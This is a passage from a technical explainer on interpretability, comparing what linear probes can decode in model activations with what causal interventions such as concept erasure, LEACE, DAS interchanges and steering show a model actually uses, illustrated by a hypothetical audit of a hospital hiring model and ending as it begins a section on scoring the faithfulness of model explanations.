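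## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

To find out whether the hospital's model uses experience, and not just whether a probe can read it, the auditor has to change the model's activations and see whether its recommendations change. She can erase experience from an activation or replace one applicant's value for experience with another's.

### Information that a task does not need

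Networks often encode information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They selected training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past-tense from present-tense sentences. On one network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it might have helped. Across four networks and three grammatical properties, the difference was never more than three percentage points.

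Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same network started from random vectors, tense accuracy fell to about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training.

A network trained only on past-tense sentences has had no reason to learn to ignore tense, so its answers might change if it met a present-tense sentence. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial task that avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The presence of the "c" varied throughout training and had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information.

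### Erasing a concept

If a model relies on a property, removing that property from its activations should change its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from every activation. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is h′ = h − (w·h)w.
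3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Since w·h′ = 0, h′ has no component along w.

Removing any large part of an activation is likely to do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if erasing it did more harm than removing the random directions. In another control, they gave the true labels back to the model after erasure and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

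They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with 94% accuracy because its input contained them. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the probe and of BERT's word predictions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Words, random removal | Words, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
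| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. BERT's predictions do depend on parts of speech. Erasing information about the 12 types lowered its accuracy at guessing hidden words from 57% to 33%, while erasing random information lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell most for particles such as "to", from 96% to 19%, and for conjunctions such as "and", from 78% to 4%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

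Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but their control gives little support for this. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing any 738 directions destroys almost all the information in them. Accuracy at predicting hidden words was 4.7% both after erasing grammatical relations and after removing random directions.

There was almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from erasing it (0.085). This is weak evidence, because the test covered only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for each. The phrase boundaries are a better example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, though only for this layer and task. On hidden words, erasing the boundaries from the last layer lowered performance by about one point, and the middle layers relied on them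 more.

Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier erasure removed. After Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A concept can therefore seem unused because later layers restored it after the erasure.

### Erasing with a single formula

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated rounds with one calculation. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula can be written as

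h′ = h − [f·(h − μ) / (f·c)] c

where μ is the average activation, c lists the covariance of each entry with the label, and f = Σ⁻¹c. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, f is a filter and c is the corresponding pattern. The formula uses the filter to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and subtracts that amount along the pattern. Among all linear edits that equalise the class averages, this one changes the activations least.

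The earlier model that ignores experience shows why this helps. Its activation is h = (s + n, n), where s stands for experience and n for a long résumé, and its score is n. With the filter (1, −1) and the pattern (0.25, 0), the formula gives

h′ = (n + 0.5, n)

Experience is gone and the model's score is unchanged, so the auditor correctly concludes that the model did not use experience.

Amnesic probing's first round instead removes the direction (1, −1), which leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2). The score now depends on experience, which it did not before. Experience is also still decodable, so the next round removes the remaining direction and leaves nothing. The auditor might conclude from the damage that the model had used experience. The control would catch this error, because removing two random directions would do the same damage.

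An auditor should not check the erasure by AUROC alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still distinguish two groups by that measure when their averages are equal. Suppose three inexperienced applicants score 0, 0 and 3, and three experienced applicants each score 1. Both groups average 1, but the experienced applicant scores higher in two thirds of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

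The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, so a deep network might still extract the concept nonlinearly and use it. *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn to stop later layers from rebuilding it.

It is hard to be sure that an edit to activations removes only the intended property. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), Amini, Pimentel and colleagues therefore edited the input instead. They changed the gender of a noun in Spanish sentences, along with every word that has to agree with it, so that "el programador talentoso" became "la programadora talentosa". They found that the language model RoBERTa was much more likely to predict the adjective for "beautiful" with feminine nouns and the one for "rational" with masculine nouns. Such an edit can show that the output depends on gender, but not which direction in the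 activations carries the effect.

### Swapping a concept between two inputs

An interchange tests a more specific prediction than erasure does. The auditor takes a base applicant and a source applicant and changes the base activation to

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

where v is a direction of length 1. The component along v now has the source's value and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. If v carries experience and the model uses it, the recommendation should change as though the base applicant had the source's experience.

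An example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows why the choice of direction matters. Their small network answers yes only if both of its inputs are yes. Suppose the inputs are whether a nurse is experienced (x₁) and licensed (x₂), and the network computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

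score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The model recommends applicants with a positive score. The base applicant is licensed but inexperienced, with h = (−0.34, 0.94) and a score of −1.2. The source applicant is licensed and experienced, with h = (0.60, 1.28) and a score of 0.08.

Copying h₁ from the source to the base changes the score to 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still a rejection. If h₁ alone stored experience, the copy should have produced a recommendation. The network does use experience, but stores it along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which mixes both entries. The base has a component of 0 along that direction and the source has 1. Replacing the base's component with the source's changes the base activation to (0.60, 1.28), and the network then recommends the applicant.

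Geiger and colleagues' method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), finds such directions automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space, performs many swaps, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match what the concept predicts. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measures this share on swaps that the search did not use. The original method needs a separate search for the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns this number along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

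Geiger and colleagues trained a network to say whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed. DAS found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" that gave the predicted output in every swap. It also scored 100% on a language model that had to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But further analysis showed that the directions it found there encoded the identities of the two words separately, not the relation between them. A perfect score therefore does not guarantee that the directions represent the concept researchers named.

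Swaps can also produce activations unlike those of any real input, the subject of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

### How an accurate probe can point the wrong way

An auditor might test whether a model uses a concept by swapping activations along a probe's direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that this test can fail even when the probe is very accurate and the model uses the concept, because of how regression chooses the probe's weights.

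Their probes predict a number f, such as a birth year, from n activations. Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. With λ = 0 it is ordinary, unregularised regression. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Because of this, one can solve for the weight on each direction separately. If zⱼ is the position of example j along one direction, and both z and f have an average of zero, the weight w minimises

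Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives wΣⱼzⱼ² + λw = Σⱼzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by n and solving for w gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between z and f, and the variance is that of z.

Suppose the model uses a high-variance direction, with variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and ignores a low-variance direction, with variance 0.0001. The low-variance direction is unrelated to the target but has a covariance of 0.00011 with it by chance, which is typical for 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1.

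| Direction | Weight, unregularised | Weight, λ/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 1 / 5 = 0.2 |
| Quiet | 0.00011 / 0.0001 = 1.1 | 0.00011 / 1.0001 ≈ 0.00011 |

Without regularisation, the quiet direction gets the larger weight because the formula divides by its tiny variance. This direction hardly affects the probe's predictions, since activations vary so little along it. A typical deviation along the strong direction moves the prediction by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, while one along the quiet direction moves it by only 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011. But the quiet direction accounts for 95% of the squared weight, so the probe points mostly along it. Swapping two people's components along the probe's direction would therefore transfer only about 5% of their difference along the strong direction. With λ/n = 1, the swap would transfer practically all of that difference.

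Emneby and colleagues tested whether two models use what a probe reads. The first was a small transformer trained on symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, it has to track how likely each state is, and the probe reads these probabilities. Because the correct output for any set of probabilities is known exactly, the researchers could steer the activations along the probe's directions and check the result. The second was Llama-2-7B, which had to complete the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The researchers swapped components between people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the person the components came from.

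For each model, they fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and chose the probe whose interventions worked best. They also ran DAS, which learns from intervention outcomes alone. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| Model | Direction | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
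| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the unregularised probe decodes best, but intervening with it barely changes the output. On Llama, the error after intervention is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes decode less well, but their directions are much closer to the one found with DAS.

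Testing on held-out data would have exposed the problem in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the examples, the unregularised probe's error was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. But in the small transformer, the unregularised probe had almost no effect on the output even though its held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's.

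The small transformer's main results do not depend on sampling noise, because the data included every sequence of up to eight symbols. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not explain why this direction covaried with the target. A variance that small could be rounding error, in which case standard numerical safeguards might prevent this particular failure.

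They also checked whether the quiet directions in Llama had an effect in combination. A DAS search over the 100 components with the largest weights, which held 35% of the unregularised probe's squared weight, found no effective direction.

The chosen Llama probe put little weight on the component with the most variance (25,570), so ridge regression does not simply pick the highest-variance directions. As the penalty λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no label, the weights then point along the difference between the class means, which picks up anything correlated with the concept. In both models, the interventions worked best at an intermediate penalty.

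The theory explains why unregularised probes can fail but does not guarantee that ridge probes succeed. Even the best ridge probe removed only about half of the intervention error in Llama, the only large model in the study. The theory is about regression on continuous quantities, whereas most concept probes use logistic regression. The ridge probe's good results are also partly due to selection, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its intervention results. The probe's closeness to DAS is more informative, since they fitted each candidate probe only to decode the target.

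### Decoding without use, and use without decoding

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches, computes activations for each patch, and gives its answer from an additional summary token. The researchers replaced the whole activation at one position with the activation from another image.

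Researchers copied the middle-layer activation of a shape in a two-shape image to the same shape in a one-shape image, and the network's answer for the one-shape image changed from 1 to 2. Yet linear probes could not read the count accurately from such activations. In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' activations with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

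Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still gathering the count from the shapes into the summary token. Activations copied from images with three or four shapes often moved the answer only part of the way, so they may carry an imprecise count. A linear probe could also miss information stored in another form. Either way, an auditor who searched only where the probe was most accurate would have missed activations that affect the answer.

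In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the same directions to test both decoding and steering. They derived a direction for each category, such as "part of France", and tested whether it identified the places that belong there. They then subtracted "part of France" from the activation for Paris, added "part of Germany", and counted the intervention as a success if the model now preferred Germany.

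For categories of organisms, the directions identified the right category 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. Steering with them succeeded in 65% of cases in the Llama model but only 12% in the Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with random directions of the same size succeeded in 0.14% of cases, compared with 56% for the learned directions, so the effect depends on the direction. Directions learned in one subject area often still decoded categories in another, but steering with them was much less effective.

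Decoding and steering are somewhat related, however. Sakata and colleagues' method was better than an ordinary linear classifier at both in most settings. Even when a steering score is low, the model might still use the category through a different direction.

The same caution applies to *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which followed six Pythia language models through training. From the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, probes could read the target of simple tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the answers worse. Chance would produce about two such results, and a smaller replication on another model family was weak.

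By the end of training, the largest model's own answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.909, so the model must have obtained the relevant information somehow. Xun's result is evidence that the probe's direction was a poor way to control the answer, not that the model made no use of the target.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied what produces a probe's score. They replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B with a substitute built from sparse features, each active on only some inputs. For every prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the next word. They then removed features that contributed to one but not the other.

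| Features removed | Change in toxicity score (originally 102.5) | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only those behind the probe's score | −61.2 | 0% |
| Only those behind the next word | −0.7 | 100% |
| Those behind both | −66.0 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and produce the output. But they had sorted the features by what they contributed to, which created some of this separation. The features that contributed to both the representation and the output matter more for an audit, because removing them lowered the toxicity score and often changed the next word. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the probe changed the next word in 25% of cases. The test does not measure whether a concept influences later words.

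### Testing the experience probe

The hospital's auditor can fit probes at several layers with several penalties, then compare how the model's output changes when she swaps what each probe reads between two applicants. She needs pairs of applicants who differ in experience but are otherwise similar. She should use some pairs to choose the probe and report its results on others.

The auditor also needs to know how large the effect should be. In Emneby and colleagues' experiments, the source's birth decade supplied the correct answer, but nobody knows in advance how much experience ought to change a recommendation. She can estimate this by adding or removing experience in the résumé itself and recording how the model's score changes. If the edit raises the score by 2 points and the swap raises it by 1.5, the probe's direction accounts for much of the effect. If the swap raises it by only 0.1,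 the model responds to experience but mostly not through that direction, and she could use DAS to look for a better one.

Swaps along random directions and swaps between two equally experienced applicants show how much the score moves for reasons other than experience. The latter should have almost no effect. She can also erase the information about experience at every layer and repeat the résumé edits. If the model relied on that information, the edits should change its score much less than before.

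## How an intervention can give the wrong answer

Suppose the hospital's auditor erases experience from the activations and the model's recommendations change. The model may have used experience, or the erasure may have damaged something else. If the recommendations stay the same, the model may still have used experience. The erasure may have been incomplete, or another part of the model may have made up for the loss.

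### Removing too much

Erasure uses a probe to find the concept, so it also removes anything else the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept has its own entries in the activation and those entries alone predict the labels perfectly.

The proof is about max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. On perfectly separable data, logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough. Suppose a nurse's activation is (q, e), where q represents her licence and e her experience, and the model's score is q.

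| Applicant | (q, e) | Distance from boundary, using e | Distance, using (q + e)/√2 | Score before erasure | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, licensed | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Experienced, unlicensed | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | −1 | −2 |
| Inexperienced, licensed | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| Inexperienced, unlicensed | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | −1 | 0 |

A probe that uses only e classifies everyone correctly, but the nearest applicants are only 1 unit from its decision boundary. Using the licence as well raises that distance to 1.41, so the max-margin probe points along (1, 1)/√2. Removing this direction changes the model's score from q to (q − e)/2, so experience, which had no effect on the score before, now lowers it.

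A better probe would not always help. If licence and experience agree for 80% of applicants, the licence alone predicts experience with 80% accuracy. Erasing experience until no classifier can predict it better than chance therefore has to remove information about the licence too.

Kumar and colleagues tested repeated removal on classifiers trained only on examples with one value of a concept, so that they would not learn to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Removing the concept should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever concept and task were correlated in the data used for the removal. In two similar tests on tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

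Stopping the removal at the first drop in accuracy did not solve the problem. In one artificial task, the concept was sentence length, which agreed with the correct answer in 80% of examples. When the removal stopped at that first drop, the classifier depended on length more than it had before the removal. Changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers use the concept. Its control, removing random directions, would probably not reveal the error. Removing a few random directions out of several hundred hardly affects the features the task needs, whereas the probe's directions contain those features.

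They recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept. The hospital's auditor could take the activations for résumés of experienced nurses only, train a small classifier on them to recognise licensed nurses, and then apply her erasure. If the classifier gets worse, the erasure also removes information about licences. She should also balance licence and experience in the data before fitting the erasure.

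### Removing too little

Erasure can also leave part of a concept behind, as when Klein reduced a probe's sensitivity to gender without eliminating it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures for an intervention. Completeness is how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang, which compares real with random labels.)

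They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where it has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun just before the blank, "keys", is singular or plural. To measure both, they trained separate validation probes on other sentences, chosen so that the two properties were independent.

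If an intervention is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, its completeness is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". If it is meant to remove the property, the ideal probability is 0.5, and

completeness = 1 − 2 × |probability of "plural" − 0.5|

Selectivity comes from the validation probe for the other noun:

selectivity = 1 − (change in probability) / (largest possible change)

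For example, if that probe's probability for "plural" falls from 0.9 to 0.63, selectivity is 1 − 0.27/0.9 = 0.7. The table shows results for BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength that best balanced the two measures.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes probe directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes a small set of directions chosen by optimisation | 0.30 | 0.78 |
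| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that after the removal the validation probe still assigned one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. Making an intervention stronger eventually lowered its selectivity, and no method did well in every layer. Methods based on nonlinear probes had the best balance in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

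INLP scores lower on completeness than AlterRep, although both use the same probes. Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because INLP removes the concept. An English subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces an activation without a number, and the validation probes were not trained on any. If they are right, some of INLP's low score may reflect the validation probes' failure on unfamiliar activations.

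These measures are also circular, because they use one probe to check an intervention built on another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a new method on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, but it also measures completeness with validation probes. BERT's answers are better evidence. BERT normally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep brought this close to zero at most intervention strengths, as one would expect if AlterRep had reversed the subject's grammatical number.

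### Activating a dormant route

Swapping a component between two inputs can change the output through a route that the model normally doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input x to its output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher takes a base input of 1 and replaces one component at a time with its value for a source input of 5.

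| Direction copied | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the disconnected entry, h₁, with the dormant one, h₂. The two inputs differ along this direction because of h₁, but the swap adds the difference to both entries. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has on real inputs, and the output becomes 5, as it would if the swap had copied x through h₃.

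Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John gives something to. The right next word is "Mary", the name that is not repeated. The model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. They then repeated the swap twice, once without the part of the direction that was disconnected from the output (or, for the residual stream, from the attention heads that mainly produce the answer), and once with the whole activation.

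The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. The figures in brackets are the share of sentences where the model switched to the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
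| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. The MLP result came from a test on new names and sentence patterns, so that kind of test did not expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

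In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They consider such directions real facts about how a network represents information. In the small network, rotating the coordinates can make the supposedly illusory direction look like the natural carrier of x. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but argue that in a real model the rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

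Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject h₃, the right answer. Without its disconnected part, h₃ becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on the vector's reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse, but it restores the output to 5. The test still can't distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction in this network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 once its disconnected part is removed and it is rescaled. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs instead of one.

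Their other objection is that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. They note that a 50% reduction in preference could mean the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 initially preferred the right name by about 33 to 1, so a 46.7% reduction would bring that down to roughly 6 to 1. The swap had an effect, but usually not enough to change the answer.

The two teams' measurements agree. Wu and colleagues' DAS directions switched about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. An auditor can therefore follow Makelov and colleagues' advice without deciding what to call the effect. She should search in the residual stream, which every update to a token position passes through, and compare the effect of swapping one direction with that of swapping the whole activation. If only the single direction has an effect, she should suspect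 a dormant route.

### Activations that no input produces

The swap in the small network went wrong because it set h₂ to a value that no input produces. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to an activation, can produce such values more easily because the researcher chooses the multiple.

Suppose that z, the component along the auditor's experience direction, lies between 0 and 2 for every résumé, and that the model adds max(0, z − 4) to its score. This term is zero for all real applicants, so none of their recommendations depend on z. If the auditor raises z from 1 to 6 for one applicant, the score rises by 2. She learns from this that the direction can affect recommendations, but not whether it affects them for real applicants.

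An interchange at natural magnitude avoids this error. It gives z the value it has for another applicant, so z stays between 0 and 2 and the score does not change. Emneby and colleagues used such interchanges for birth years in Llama-2-7B. They steered their small transformer, but kept the represented probabilities between 0 and 1.

This only partly solves the problem, because each component can have a normal value even when no input produces the combination. In the small network, the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 came from a real input, but no input produces the resulting activation, (3, 2, 1). Swapping experience between two nurses could similarly produce an activation that represents thirty years of work and an age of 25.

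Another approach is to train a model on the kind of state that an intervention will later create. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. During training, they replaced random words with a mask and had the model reconstruct them. The model learned to handle a position with no information, so masking a word to measure its influence does not put the model in an unfamiliar state.

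Training a model with masked words does not necessarily teach it to handle a missing concept. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues added a separate module just before the output, so that each concept contributes an exact term to the sum that gives the next-word scores. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. An auditor cannot add these features to an existing model, but she can check how far her edited activations are from those of real résumés.

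### When other components compensate

If erasing a concept has no effect, the model may still have used it. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that later components in a language model can act as backups that are normally inactive on a task but become active when a researcher disables the component that usually performs it.

For example, suppose component A adds 1 to the score of an experienced applicant, and component B adds 1 only if A has added nothing. When the auditor disables A, B adds 1 instead, so the score stays at 1 and A appears to do nothing. Disabling both lowers the score to 0. An auditor who doesn't know about B can look for later components whose outputs change when she disables A. If some of those changes offset the loss, the unchanged recommendation is not evidence that the model ignored experience.

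A null result can also occur because the concept is spread over several components. Wu and colleagues looked for the position of the repeated name in one GPT-2 layer's attention heads, the parallel units that carry information between tokens. Swaps in the layer's combined attention output switched about 48% of answers, but swaps in any single head switched none. Swaps in a pair of heads that earlier work had identified as important switched fewer than 20%. An auditor who tested the heads one by one would have wrongly concluded that the layer plays no part.

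### Maps that can match any algorithm

An interchange relies on a map between the model's activations and the concepts in an explanation. The map, which in DAS is a rotation and therefore linear, converts an activation into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates, and the inverse map converts the result back into an activation. If the outputs change as a proposed algorithm predicts, that counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

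Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this evidence is worthless if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm then matches any network perfectly, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
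4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the correct answers for the task, as the algorithm does.

The second condition means that each activation identifies its input, and the third means that for every output the algorithm might require, some activation produces it. An unrestricted map can therefore work roughly like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their activations, works out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and selects an activation that produces that answer. The map itself computes the algorithm, much as a sufficiently powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

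Suppose a hiring model recommends all nurses who are both experienced and licensed, and no others. It could check experience first and then the licence, or it could count how many of the two requirements a nurse meets and check whether the count is two. If any map between an algorithm's steps and the model's activations is allowed, both algorithms could get a perfect score on an intervention test, so the score would not show which intermediate steps the model takes.

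The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They had Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm they tested first determines the order of the names and then chooses the answer. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

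The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. With linear maps, the match instead rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

One reply is therefore to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. But if the model doesn't encode its concepts linearly, a linear search may miss a concept that the model uses. Canby and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that this could matter, because nonlinear interventions balanced completeness and selectivity better than linear ones in most layers.

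Another reply is to test whether the map generalises. The theorem doesn't cover unseen inputs, and a lookup table should fail on them. An ordinary held-out test is not strict enough, because Sutter and colleagues' maps achieved their scores on held-out examples. A stricter test would also change the names and sentence patterns. Training also doesn't always find a matching map. In a task with four inputs, an algorithm that passes on the first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their nonlinear maps.

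The hospital's auditor can check her result most directly by repeating her whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. If her map finds "experience" there too, with the same success rate, her result on the real model isn't evidence that the model uses experience.

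## Auditing a model's stated reasons against its activations

The hospital's auditor wanted a probe to check the reasons the model gives for its recommendations. Researchers have begun to automate such checks. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) grades explanations using both detection and intervention, with enough published detail for a reader to trace how a score is produced.

### From an explanation to a score

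NeuroFaith asks a model for an answer and then for a simple explanation of it. The grading has three steps:

1. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, picks out the concepts that the explanation cites.
2. For each concept, the researchers either look for it in the activations that produced the answer, or subtract it from them and see whether the answer becomes less likely.
3. The share of cited concepts that pass this test is the faithfulness score.

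If an explanation cites experience, training and references, and two of them pass, the score is 0.67.

The score covers only one of the two faults that Luo and colleagues distinguish. It falls when an explanation cites something that had no influence, but not when the explanation omits something that did, so the nursing explanations that never mentioned gender could have scored 1.

The first step depends on Qwen correctly extracting concepts from explanations, and the later steps depend on stronger assumptions. Bhan and colleagues found that Qwen was 99.5% accurate at extracting concepts from complete chains of facts, which are tidier than real explanations. When they used another model, Phi-4, for the extraction, the new scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original ones.

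### Looking for an intermediate step

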